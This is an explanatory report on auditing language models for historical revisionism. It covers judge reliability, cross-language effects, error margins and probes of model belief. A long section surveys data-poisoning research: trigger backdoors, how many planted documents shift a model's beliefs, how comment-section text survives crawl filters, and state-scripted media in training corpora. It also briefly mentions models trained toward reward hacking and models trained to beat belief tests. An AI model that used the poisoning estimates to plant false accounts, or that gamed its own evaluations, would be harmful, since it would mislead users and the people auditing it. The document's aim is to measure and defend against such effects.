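Scoring involves a similar trade-off. HistoricalMisinfo collected about 27,500 answers from five models to 5,500 neutral prompts, not counting answers to prompts that asked for revisionism. That is far too many for historians to read. The team had five graduate students in language technology rate 30 of the answers. The judges' majority matched the students' majority 86% of the time, and the students agreed with each other less often than that. This is somewhat reassuring, but 30 is a small sample and the students were not historians.

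The choice of judge can change the result considerably. One judge failed 8% of GPT-4.1-mini's neutral answers, and another failed 28%. Under revisionist prompts, the Gemma 3 judge rated GPT-4.1-mini and Grok-3-mini the worst of the five models, while the other two judges rated them the best. Two of the judges were made by companies whose models were being tested.

*Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a more cautious design to study disputed inventions. It used two judges from different developers, and neither scored its own answers. The judges agreed 98% of the time on whether an answer named a particular inventor, but only 79% of the time when rating, on a three-level scale, how disputed the answer made the credit look. This is a good reason to give judges narrow questions, since "Does the answer name the general who gave the order?" will probably produce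 more consistent scores than "Is the answer revisionist?"

### Language and web search

The language of a prompt can change whom a model credits with an invention. Guey and colleagues asked 11 models about 21 disputes in 12 languages and analysed 75,896 answers. The models named Alexander Popov as an inventor of radio 85% of the time when asked in Russian, 37 percentage points more often than in other languages. They named Bi Sheng, a Chinese pioneer of printing, 19 points more often in Chinese. Language made little difference for figures who are famous everywhere, such as Bell and Newton, because models named them nearly every time. Asking in the language associated with a claimant raised the odds of a mention by about 80%, with a 95% interval of 33% to 143%. Only 4.6% of all answers presented one claimant as settled fact, so language mostly affected which claimants were mentioned, not whether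 the answer presented the credit as disputed.

Other studies suggest that the effect depends on the subject. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) reports near-perfect agreement between languages on Ottoman rule and on the Holocaust in Romania, but Hungarian answers diverged on the population of Transylvania, which Hungary and Romania have long disputed. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), where models scored the development of state and society in different countries, translating the prompts for five countries had little effect, and the models often reasoned in English anyway. Language probably matters most when two national traditions differ on the same event, and perhaps also when models describe governments. An audit of a border massacre should therefore use the languages of both sides, with native speakers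 to check the translations. An audit in English alone costs less but provides little evidence of what people in the region read.

Web search makes at least as much difference. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that turning search off raised error rates by 31 to 46 points on recent news questions. But *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that turning search on lowered accuracy on two benchmarks of bias and safety, neither of them historical. On one of them, search also changed whether the chat app or the developer's programming interface gave more accurate answers. Many auditors use the programming interface because it is easy to automate, while most of the public uses the app.

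The assessor should ideally test with search off, to see what training stored, and with search on, to see what users get. This doubles the work. An assessor who can run only one test should choose based on the type of control being studied. If a publisher has quietly edited its archive since the model's training ended, or the Kremlin has made a new claim about the war in Ukraine since then, only the test with search on can detect an effect.

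### How precise the result is

Suppose an assessor puts 500 prompts to a model, each about a different event, and finds 60 revisionist answers. The rate is 60 ÷ 500, or 12%. A different sample of 500 events would have given a slightly different rate, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for how different:

standard error = √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of prompts) = √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 500) ≈ 1.45 percentage points

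Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 2.8 points around the 12% rate, or roughly 9% to 15%.

This assumes that the 500 answers are independent. They would not be if the assessor had written ten prompts on each of 50 events, because a model that misdescribes a massacre in a speech will often misdescribe it in a museum label too. If all ten answers about each event always agreed, the assessor would have only 50 independent observations, and the margin would be 9 points. In general, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1) × r), where m is the number of prompts per event and r is the correlation between answers about the same event. With ten prompts per event and a correlation of 0.3, the margin is 5.5 points.

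The correction can be large. Miller found that it tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage, and nearly doubled it on a mathematics test with each question in several languages. So 50 prompts translated into ten languages provide less evidence than 500 separate prompts. In HistoricalMisinfo, Grok-3-mini's 10.6% has a margin of error of 0.8 points if all 5,500 answers are independent, and 2.7 points if the 11 answers about each event always agree. The gap between Grok-3-mini and Mistral's model is much larger than either margin, but the gap between Grok-3-mini and GPT-4.1-mini is probably too small to rank them.

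Asking each prompt several times reduces the standard error, but only up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, where questions range evenly from easy to hard, four answers per question halve the variance (the square of the standard error) compared with one answer, and even unlimited answers would cut it by only two-thirds. Once each prompt has a few answers, it is better to spend the money on more events.

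An assessor should compare two models prompt by prompt. Say a second model gives 45 revisionist answers to the same 500 prompts, and the first model also gave revisionist answers to 29 of those 45. Comparing only the totals shows a difference of 3 percentage points, give or take 3.8, which could easily be chance. Accounting for the overlap narrows the margin to 2.7 points, so the difference is probably real.

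The formula is unreliable for small audits, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such approximations with fewer than a few hundred data points. If a model gives no revisionist answers to 30 prompts, the formula produces a margin of error of zero. Yet a model with a true rate of 10% would give no revisionist answers to 30 independent prompts about 4% of the time.

None of these margins include the judge's mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that uses a sample of answers labelled by people. Suppose the sample shows that the judge catches 90% of revisionist answers but also wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. The corrected rate is then:

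(observed rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate) = (0.12 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 8.2%

About 41 of the 500 answers (8.2%) were therefore revisionist. The judge flagged 37 of them, along with 23 sound answers, for a total of 60. Because most answers were sound, a 5% false alarm rate was enough to produce more than a third of the flags. If the assessor estimated the judge's error rates from 100 revisionist and 100 sound answers, the margin on the 8.2% would be roughly 5.7 points, twice the original margin, so better labelling would improve this audit more than another thousand prompts would.

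A judge's error rates may also differ between the models it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that, on biology exam questions, one judge was barely better than chance on one model's answers but clearly better than chance on another's. When a judge's accuracy differs this much, applying the same correction to both models can make the better one look worse. People therefore need to label a sample of answers from every model in a comparison.

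### Telling a repeated phrase from a held belief

Suppose the model's answer repeats the ministry's claim that 12 rioters died in the massacre. The model may have learned a sentence that often follows the town's name, or it may reason from the claim as it does from other facts. Further direct questions will not distinguish between these possibilities, because the memorised sentence can answer them all.

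The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers know exactly what false claim a model has learned. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. A language model writes documents that treat a false claim as true, and the researchers continue training another model on them. In one case, the documents reported that a Delaware judge had upheld Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, when the judge had struck it down. The trained models generally gave the false version in multiple-choice and open-ended answers. When shown both versions together and asked which was more likely, they were better at identifying the true one, especially if the false claim was implausible. An audit that never shows the model the documented account may therefore overestimate how firmly it holds the revisionist one.

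The three tests that Slocum and colleagues used on such claims each have a counterpart in a historical audit.

To test whether a claim carries over to other tasks, the assessor can ask the model to plan a memorial with one plaque for each victim, leaving the death toll out of the request. If the model orders 12 plaques, it is using the ministry's figure. If it orders 200, it has probably only learned to repeat that figure. Slocum and colleagues tested models with coding tasks, questions about consequences, and rough estimates several steps removed from the claim. Training on varied documents and training on paraphrases of a single account produced similar results on direct questions, but the paraphrases changed answers to the indirect ones much less. A hundred reprints of one communiqué may likewise teach a model to recite it without much effect on its reasoning.

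**Surviving challenge.** The researchers had a second model argue against the false claims, and they also told models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. Most claims learned from documents survived each challenge, and asking a model to think for longer made little difference. Since pressure can also make models abandon well-established facts, the assessor should challenge some undisputed facts in the same way and check whether the model abandons the massacre claim sooner.

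Researchers can test whether a model represents a disputed claim the way it represents known facts. They record the model's internal activity on statements known to be true or false, train a simple classifier called a probe to tell the two apart, and apply it to the disputed claim. In tests by Slocum and colleagues, ordinary probes classed most of the false claims as true, including claims given only in the prompt, which the models dropped when challenged. A "true" result alone is therefore weak evidence of belief. The researchers then trained stricter probes to find differences between false claims learned from documents and genuine facts. These caught most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. Most historical disputes involve such plausible claims about particular events. The test also requires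 access to the model's internals, which rules out ChatGPT and most other commercial chatbots.

A developer can also weaken these tests by training a model to pass them. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) rewarded a model for acting on false claims in its prompt without mentioning where the claims came from. Its scores on some belief tests rose, but the researchers warn that training against a measure makes it harder to trust. They therefore checked whether words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the model's internal activity as it answered. An assessor without access to a model's internal activity can at least keep some audit questions unpublished.

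Beliefs about facts may also be easier to instil than general attitudes. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, or gaming the scoring of a task, as compatible with good behaviour. Reward hacking still led to wider misbehaviour. The experiment did not involve history, but it is a reason not to assume that a model which has learned a ministry's facts has also adopted the ministry's interpretation of them.

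These tests can help the assessor work out who is responsible for a false answer. Casademunt and colleagues found that censored Qwen3 models could identify their own false answers nearly as well as an uncensored model. The models had evidently learned the facts from their training data, so the falsehoods came from the developer's post-training and not from missing records. If a model applies the ministry's figure to the memorial, defends it when challenged and cannot recognise it as false, the records it learned from are a much more likely cause.

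## Estimating how much altered text changes a model's belief

If an audit finds that a model has adopted a ministry's claim that 12 rioters died, the assessor has to judge whether the ministry's text could have caused it. The best evidence comes from experiments in *data poisoning*, in which researchers add altered text to their own models' training data and so know exactly how much of it each model learned from. The best-known result, that 250 documents can poison models of very different sizes, is about hidden triggers and is a poor guide to what a model will believe about a massacre.

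### Triggers and beliefs

Carlini and colleagues started much of this work with *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2024), which showed that outsiders could change some of the text developers download for training. They conservatively estimated that outsiders could modify 6.5% of English Wikipedia. It remained unclear how much training on such text would change a model.

For *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poison. Three of their four attacks used a trigger, a string of characters that makes the model misbehave when it appears in a prompt, for example by responding with gibberish. The fourth had no trigger and targeted beliefs, using poison that gave a wrong or one-sided answer to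 100 comparisons. Half of these were factual, such as whether Texas is larger than California. After post-training, the poisoned models still consistently favoured the planted answers more than clean models did.

The team also looked for the smallest effective dose, but only for the gibberish attack, which still worked at 0.001% of tokens. That figure doesn't measure the dose needed to change a belief.

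They argued that 0.1% was achievable, because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the corpus for the Allen Institute's original OLMo models, and 6.5% of that is nearly 0.3%. For Olmo 3, the same calculation gives about 0.003%, because encyclopedia text made up only 0.04% of its pretraining tokens. Copies of Wikipedia articles on other websites would raise this figure somewhat.

The figure of 250 documents comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave each model 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger to gibberish. The attack needed more than 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter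 model's training tokens.

Clean text probably did little to dilute the poison because none of it contained the trigger string, so the model had no contrary examples of what should follow it. In the case of a massacre, if other documents name the town and report about 200 deaths, each one counteracts the ministry's figure of 12. Souly and colleagues also tested a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and found that a similar-looking string had little effect. That behaviour is much narrower than a belief, which should affect the model's answers to every question on the subject.

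A trigger would also be of little use to the ministry, which wants its account to reach everyone who asks about the massacre and not just people who type a secret phrase.

Triggers need little text but are easily removed. In the study by Graf and colleagues, software rewriting left about two-thirds of planted claims intact, but preserved only 7% of the trigger strings in one attack and about 1% of the gibberish. A developer that rewrites its training text would therefore remove most triggers of this kind but keep most false claims. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text also slowly weakened the language-switching trigger. How much it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poison into the training data.

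### How much altered text reaches the corpus

Someone who adds text to a web page cannot be sure that any model will learn from it. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for text in public comment sections:

chance of inclusion = page has comments × text survives conversion to plain text × page passes the filters = 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

The team got the 3.4% figure by searching about 182,000 crawled pages for comment sections. The other two figures come from their simulation of Olmo 3's cleaning steps, which involved no live websites. Their introduction gives the result as 0.15%.

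The 0.13% is the chance for a single page, so an outsider would have to try every page in a crawl to affect that share of it. Graf and colleagues point out that it is higher than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, 0.067% of documents. But the 0.13% is a share of raw pages, while Wikipedia's is a share of the documents left after cleaning. The inserted comments also averaged only about 38 words, a small part of most pages. The comparison suggests that comment sections are not negligible, but it doesn't show that they could have more influence than Wikipedia.

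The researchers calculate that getting 250 documents into a corpus would take attempts on between 100,000 and a million pages, which they consider feasible for an automated campaign. They also found that text in automatically placed advertisements almost never appears in the plain text that crawlers save, so an assessor can largely ignore it.

A record holder that owns the pages has better odds of getting altered text into the training data. A newspaper group can change its own reports without using a comment section, so the 3.4% figure doesn't apply. About 15% of crawled pages survived the first round of filters for Olmo 3. If the group's pages are typical, about 150 of every 1,000 rewritten reports would survive that round, and later steps would remove more. The number could be much higher for well-edited English articles, and it would be close to zero for articles in Burmese. A different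 developer's filters could change all of these estimates.

### What happens after post-training

Graf and colleagues then tested how such text affects a model. They trained models of five sizes from scratch on web text from Dolma 3, with added text that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer's vaccine over Moderna's. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring the promoted company or product, using questions that were not in the training text. They repeated the test after instruction tuning, a part of post-training in which a model learns from example answers. The increases below are in percentage points over a clean model of the same size, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

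| Model size (parameters) | Increase at 0.001% of tokens | Increase at 0.1% of tokens | Increase at 0.1%, after instruction tuning | Share of the 0.1% effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

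When the altered text was laid out as a chat between a user and an assistant, the 0.1% dose had about the same effect at every model size before instruction tuning. After tuning, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model and under 15% in the two largest. The remaining increases in the larger models are only a point or two, on 60 questions, so they may not differ from zero. Plain prose, which is what newspapers print, had practically no effect after tuning in the two largest models (0.1 and −0.3 points).

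The results tentatively suggest that the amount of altered text matters more than its share of the corpus, as it does for triggers. At a dose of 0.001%, the increase before tuning rises from 3.0 to 11.2 points as models get larger, but larger models also trained on more text, so this dose meant about 26,000 tokens of altered text for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. Models that received similar amounts of altered text showed similar shifts. The 65-million-parameter model's preference moved 9.5 points with about 260,000 tokens (a dose of 0.01%), and the 709-million-parameter model's moved 11.1 points with about 280,000 tokens (a dose of 0.001%). However, clean models had little preference between the rivals, so the altered text did not have to overcome a strong one.

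Zhang and colleagues found that planted answers persisted through post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, which is hard to reconcile with the decline in this table. A larger dose can't explain the difference, because their 0.1% was spread over 100 comparisons, at about a million tokens each, while the largest model in the table received about 50 million tokens on a single comparison. The two teams used different post-training data, which may explain the different results. Until someone resolves this, an assessor should not count on post-training to remove a false account, particularly since a developer has no reason to include the massacre in its example answers.

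### Claims that other text contradicts

Preferences between car makers are a weak test of historical belief because they have no settled answer. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) used established facts instead. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 facts, such as the year World War I ended. Some of this text gave the true answer (1918) and the rest gave a plausible false one (1922).

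When 10% of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time, though some of that may have been ordinary error. When half the text was false, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time. The rate rose above 55% only when 90% or all of the text was false, and peaked at about 64% in the largest model. The abstract is misleading because it gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% to 100% false text.

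These doses are percentages of a special corpus that contained only the chosen facts, so they are closer to a share of the text on one topic than to a share of everything a model reads, and they aren't directly comparable to the 0.1% figure. On that reading, a publisher with a tenth of the documents on a massacre would have little effect, while one with nearly all of them could replace the true account in more than half of the answers. This comparison is rough, because the models already knew the true answers and the altered text came all at once at the end.

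Two of the team's other findings complicate any forecast. The model's beliefs tended to stay stable for long periods and then switch rapidly, so the absence of an effect in one model release is weak evidence that the next will be safe. Beliefs about common, concrete facts also changed more than beliefs about specialised ones, which suggests that being well known does not protect a fact.

How consistent the false text is also seems to matter. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. When the errors were random and as common as the correct solutions, an 86-million-parameter model assigned 59% of the probability to the correct ones. When every error followed the same false rule, this advantage disappeared in nearly all tests, and models favored whichever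 solution was more common. They preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. Consistent falsehoods were also competitive with the truth in Wikipedia paragraphs where, for instance, "Japan" replaced every mention of France.

If this carries over to history, scattered rumours about a massacre would partly cancel out, while a figure that a ministry repeats every time would not. But reliable accounts of a well-documented event also agree, so a consistent falsehood would still need to be common. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

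When neither account dominates, the model will probably answer inconsistently. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes four models that learned two conflicting answers to the same questions. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probabilities, and for most of the models, rewording a question drew out both answers in over 65% of cases. Such a model doesn't believe either account in the sense of asserting it consistently, but a user who asks once will see only one of them.

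The effect of a source's apparent quality is less clear. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Formality is Favored* that models prefer claims from formal text with few spelling errors, and that larger models have a stronger preference. This would favor an official communiqué over a survivor's forum post. But when Slocum and colleagues replaced the people and institutions in their false documents with well-known ones, or removed them, it made no difference to what the model believed. A ministry's claims may therefore benefit more from formal prose than from the ministry's name. Likewise, a disreputable source may not make a model doubt a claim.

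Slocum and colleagues also measured how many documents it took to teach a 70-billion-parameter model a false claim. Belief usually began to emerge between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and less plausible claims benefited from more documents. The probability the model gave a claim beforehand predicted success fairly well. In a smaller experiment, Sutradhar and Roger taught an 8-billion-parameter model 40 false facts. Its rate of belief was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500, so most of the gain came within the first 100 documents. The teams used different models and measures, so these numbers don't establish a common threshold. Both probably understate how many documents ordinary pretraining would require, because the documents in these experiments were so concentrated.

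### A changed figure and a changed story

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation without Triggers*, ran the experiment that most resembles a dispute over what happened. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that New South Wales police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had in fact announced legal action against 183 people and had charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

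The researchers trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the misleading posts, on corrected versions, or on neutral text. In the main test, 100 passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens. The researchers then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. In 15 of 36 answers, models trained on the misleading posts asserted that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answers were to prompts that did not mention arson.

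Only seven of the 15 answers contained the number 183. The others gave figures such as 13, 18 or 133 arrests. An auditor who searched for the false number would have missed more than half of the answers with the false story.

To test the number and the description separately, Tian and Rizoiu wrote passages that combined either figure with either description. When passages gave the correct number, 24, but described arrests for arson, 58% of answers told the false story. When passages gave the wrong number, 183, but described the charges accurately, no answers told the false story, although 42% repeated that number. So a publisher could mislead a model about a massacre by replacing "soldiers fired on the crowd" with "clashes broke out", and if it left "200 dead" in place, the text could still pass a fact-check of its figures.

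The same team measured how far a false fact spreads beyond direct questions. They trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on 1,000 false statements about each of several capital cities, such as that the capital of France is Berlin. In direct tests, the models then preferred the false capital 96% to 100% of the time. The models also played a guessing game in which a fixed rule chose a city based on their answers to seven yes-or-no questions. In the game, the training made the rule choose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often. Direct questions therefore greatly overstated how thoroughly the models had absorbed the claim. But that small increase understates the damage, because overall accuracy in the game fell by 3 to 26 points. This was partly because the rule more often chose a third city, which can happen when some of a model's answers fit the true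 capital and others fit the false one.

Correcting a model afterwards may not undo the harm. After further training on true statements, models that had learned false capitals in place of the true ones preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but in the game they were right only 11% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Models given the same correction but no false training scored 88% in the game. The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones. This result comes from one kind of model and three runs, but it gives reason to worry more about a holder that overwrites records than about one that adds its own version next to them.

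### Removing documents

A holder can also change the balance by deleting text. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) class withholding documents as a kind of poisoning. They expect it to produce more errors or more "I don't know" answers on the missing subject, but did not test this. Plenty of indirect evidence suggests that deletion should matter. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) concludes that a model's recall of a fact depends heavily on how often the fact appears in the training text.

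Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested removal directly in *Rewriting History*, whose title refers to a model's training history. They took partly trained versions of OLMo 2, replaced selected documents in the next stretch of training data, and reran training on that stretch. The facts they tested were simple links between two terms, such as France and Paris, that the model would normally have learned at that point.

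In one test, the team replaced every document that mentioned both terms, which was 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy fell, but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model could achieve by always guessing the most common answer. They then replaced every document that mentioned either term. This prevented the models from learning the facts, but it meant replacing 17% to 44% of the documents. When the team moved relevant documents earlier in training, the models learned the facts sooner.

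These results suggest that a holder can't reliably erase an event by deleting the reports that describe it. Suppose a group deletes every article stating that a certain general ordered the massacre. A model may still learn about the general from a biography and about the massacre from a survivors' association, and connect them. To remove every mention of the general and the town, the group would need to control far more records than most holders do. Nadkarni and colleagues note that Kandpal and colleagues (2023) had to discard 30% of the corpus to remove every document linking the terms in a set of factual questions.

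However, the experiment probably understates the effect of complete deletion. It covered a short stretch of training, so the models may have learned something from earlier documents that mentioned both terms. If the only account of a killing is in one closed archive, there may be no other source, such as a biography or a survivors' association, for a model to learn from.

The work also shows a weakness in counts of topic share. For more complicated questions, Nadkarni and colleagues used search software to find relevant documents and replaced those that ranked highest. With the better of two search methods, accuracy fell by 13 to 42 points but stayed well above the level expected from guessing. The models had evidently learned from documents the search missed. An assessor who searches a corpus for reports of a massacre will probably also miss some of the text that shaped the model's answer.

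### Applying the results to a real event

For a real event, the assessor can start with topic share. In the earlier example, a publishing group held 200 of the 500 documents on a massacre. If it rewrote all of them, the altered account would make up 40% of the text on the subject. The experiments with competing claims suggest that a model would then give the true account in most of its answers and the false one in a noticeable minority. If the owners of another 200 documents did the same, the share would reach 80%, and the model would probably give the false account in most of its answers.

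If 50,000 documents covered a war, the same 200 would be 0.4% of the text. That is far below the lowest dose that Churina and colleagues tested, which itself had little effect. A single publisher is therefore unlikely to change what models believe about the outcome of a major war by rewriting its archive. It could still change their account of one village in that war if few others wrote about the village. Some facts about a famous event can be poorly documented, so the assessor should estimate the effect separately for each disputed fact.

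It is harder to say how many documents a holder would need in the corpus of a leading commercial model. The million or so tokens per comparison that Zhang and colleagues used were about 0.001% of their corpus. For a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, with 500 tokens per document, the equivalent dose depends on what one assumes:

- If the amount of text matters, it is 1 million ÷ 500 = 2,000 documents.
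- If the share of the corpus matters, it is 0.001% × 10 trillion ÷ 500 = 200,000 documents.

A large newspaper could easily supply 2,000 articles on a subject, but only a very large organisation, such as a state with its own press, could produce 200,000. Both figures are based on the amount of text that produced a measurable bias in research models, not a firm belief, and more opposing text would raise them. They differ a hundredfold because people outside the leading companies know so little about this.

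Few experiments have used the largest models. Zhang and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on about a twentieth of the full OLMo corpus. Slocum and colleagues used a much larger model, but did not train it from scratch. Churina and colleagues call the behaviour of frontier models under this kind of poisoning an open question. The existing results also show no clear trend with model size. Larger models kept less of a planted preference after instruction tuning in one set of experiments, but were slightly more likely to adopt false facts in another. In the guessing game, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google was more affected than most of the smaller models.

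Most researchers have used text that they or a language model wrote for the experiment. Some have done extra pretraining on scripted Chinese news, which is closer to what a real record holder publishes.

Developers of frontier models could narrow the uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers put harmless triggers into large training runs at several doses, then measure which ones still work in the finished model. Triggers are a poor guide to beliefs, so a test of historical beliefs would need invented events, each with a true and a revisionist account mixed in different proportions. A company could publish the resulting dose curve without disclosing anything else about its corpus.

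## Judging the effect of a state-controlled press

A government with its own press can publish for decades on every subject it cares about, usually to influence people rather than models. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran six studies to test whether such a press already affects what chatbots write.

They started with China, where researchers can trace part of the government's role in the news. The Communist Party's Publicity Department sends scripts to newspapers, and earlier research had identified 530,694 articles from 2012 to 2022 that newspapers probably printed from these scripts. The team added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought through approved news. They call the two collections *state-coordinated media*, meaning news that the state scripts or curates. They acknowledge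 that the results of each of their six studies could have other explanations, and base their case on how well the results fit together.

### Official wording in training data

The team first looked for this text in CulturaX, a public multilingual corpus derived from Common Crawl. They compared five-word sequences in its 189 million Chinese documents with those in the state-coordinated articles. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, overlapped heavily. The rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, such as Xi Jinping or the Party Congress. The rate for football and the weather was close to the overall rate.

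These percentages are similar to topic shares, but they count pages that contain the state's wording, whoever owns the page. Only 12% of the matching pages were on a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counted pages by web address in another corpus and found that state media outlets supplied only 0.2% of the Chinese text. An assessor who searched only for state outlets' addresses would probably miss most of the official wording.

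The 1.64% is less dramatic than it may seem, because most of the matching pages share only some passages with scripted articles, and the count doesn't separate pages that adopt official wording from pages that quote it to criticise it. The team reports that matches were 41 times as common as pages from Chinese Wikipedia, but they identified the matches by their text and the Wikipedia pages by their web address. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, matches with state-coordinated media were about 12 times as common as matches with Wikipedia.

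OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their models' training data, so the team tested what the models had memorised. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages, then gave the models the first ten words of each phrase. Five models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-media phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.

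To check whether the official phrases were easier to guess, the team looked up how the official and ordinary phrases ended in a sample of CulturaX. The official ones were harder to guess, since only 6% of their openings had a single ending, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones, which included boilerplate such as disclaimers on reprinted articles. This is good evidence that the models trained on official wording, but not that this wording affected their other answers.

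### Training a model on scripted news

To test for an effect, the team further pretrained copies of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model whose training data included very little Chinese. One copy trained on scripted news, and another on unscripted articles from the same state-controlled newspapers, matched by broad topic, year and length. A third trained on ordinary Chinese web pages, from which the team had removed anything resembling state-coordinated media. Each copy trained on up to 64,000 documents. The team then used the same English examples to train each copy to answer questions.

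The team asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about Chinese politics. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a Llama model without the extra pretraining. After pretraining on 6,400 scripted articles, a copy's answer was more favourable in almost 80% of comparisons. A slightly warmer sentence could win a comparison, so this figure measures how often the answers were more favourable, not by how much. All three kinds of text made answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect.

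Some of the changes were large. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on ordinary web pages both answered yes. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country. The copy trained on unscripted news also answered no, but described China's political system as a hybrid.

Like other experiments that add text at the end of pretraining, this one probably overstates the effect the same articles would have on a commercial model, especially since Llama 2 was trained on little other Chinese text. The team presents the result as a plausible mechanism and doesn't claim to have reproduced commercial training. They did get similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

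The effect was strongest when questions were asked in Chinese, weaker in Japanese and Korean, which share some word fragments with Chinese, and smaller but still present in English. The team could therefore look for the same effect in models they could not retrain. If Chinese state media had influenced ChatGPT, its answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in two languages

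The team asked GPT-3.5 questions, such as whether Mao Zedong was a good leader, in both Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that both were in the same language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable one without knowing which language the question had been asked in. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other countries.

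A larger test that used models as judges gave similar results. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus, and in 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The gap between languages was wider in each company's larger model. Most models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but they were not consistently more favourable to Britain or the United States. This would be expected if Chinese state media defend friendly governments as well as their own.

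Researchers' questions may differ from those people really ask, so the team repeated the test with 822 Chinese prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the prompts mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. Every model again answered more favourably in Chinese.

The team also sorted a sample of political requests in WildChat by purpose. Half were for text to use in school essays and work tasks, 30% were for information or opinions, and about 18% were for editing, translation or summaries. A government's version of events may therefore reach many people through essays that a chatbot wrote for someone else.

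The commercial models in these tests are all old by now, but the project's website has results from repeating the memorisation test and both audits with models that were current when the paper appeared in May 2026. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the site, reports that newer and larger models memorise more. Larger models memorise more of everything, though, so the higher rates alone do not mean that official text has become more influential. In *state media llm*, a member of the team writes that newer models tend to be even more positive about China when asked in Chinese, so the gap between languages has evidently not disappeared as models have improved.

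### Press freedom in 37 countries

The last study tests whether the pattern extends beyond China. The team chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of a national language's speakers, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Hungary and Sweden. Each country's media therefore supply much of a model's training text in that language. The team adapted the earlier questions to each country, asked four models 4,941 of them in both English and the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

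Answers in the national language were more favourable to the government, compared with answers in English, in countries with less press freedom. In countries with the freest press, the answers were about equally favourable in both languages or somewhat less favourable in the national one. The pattern also appeared with other measures of media freedom. It was much weaker for questions about individual leaders, particularly with the Claude models, which often avoid judging politicians.

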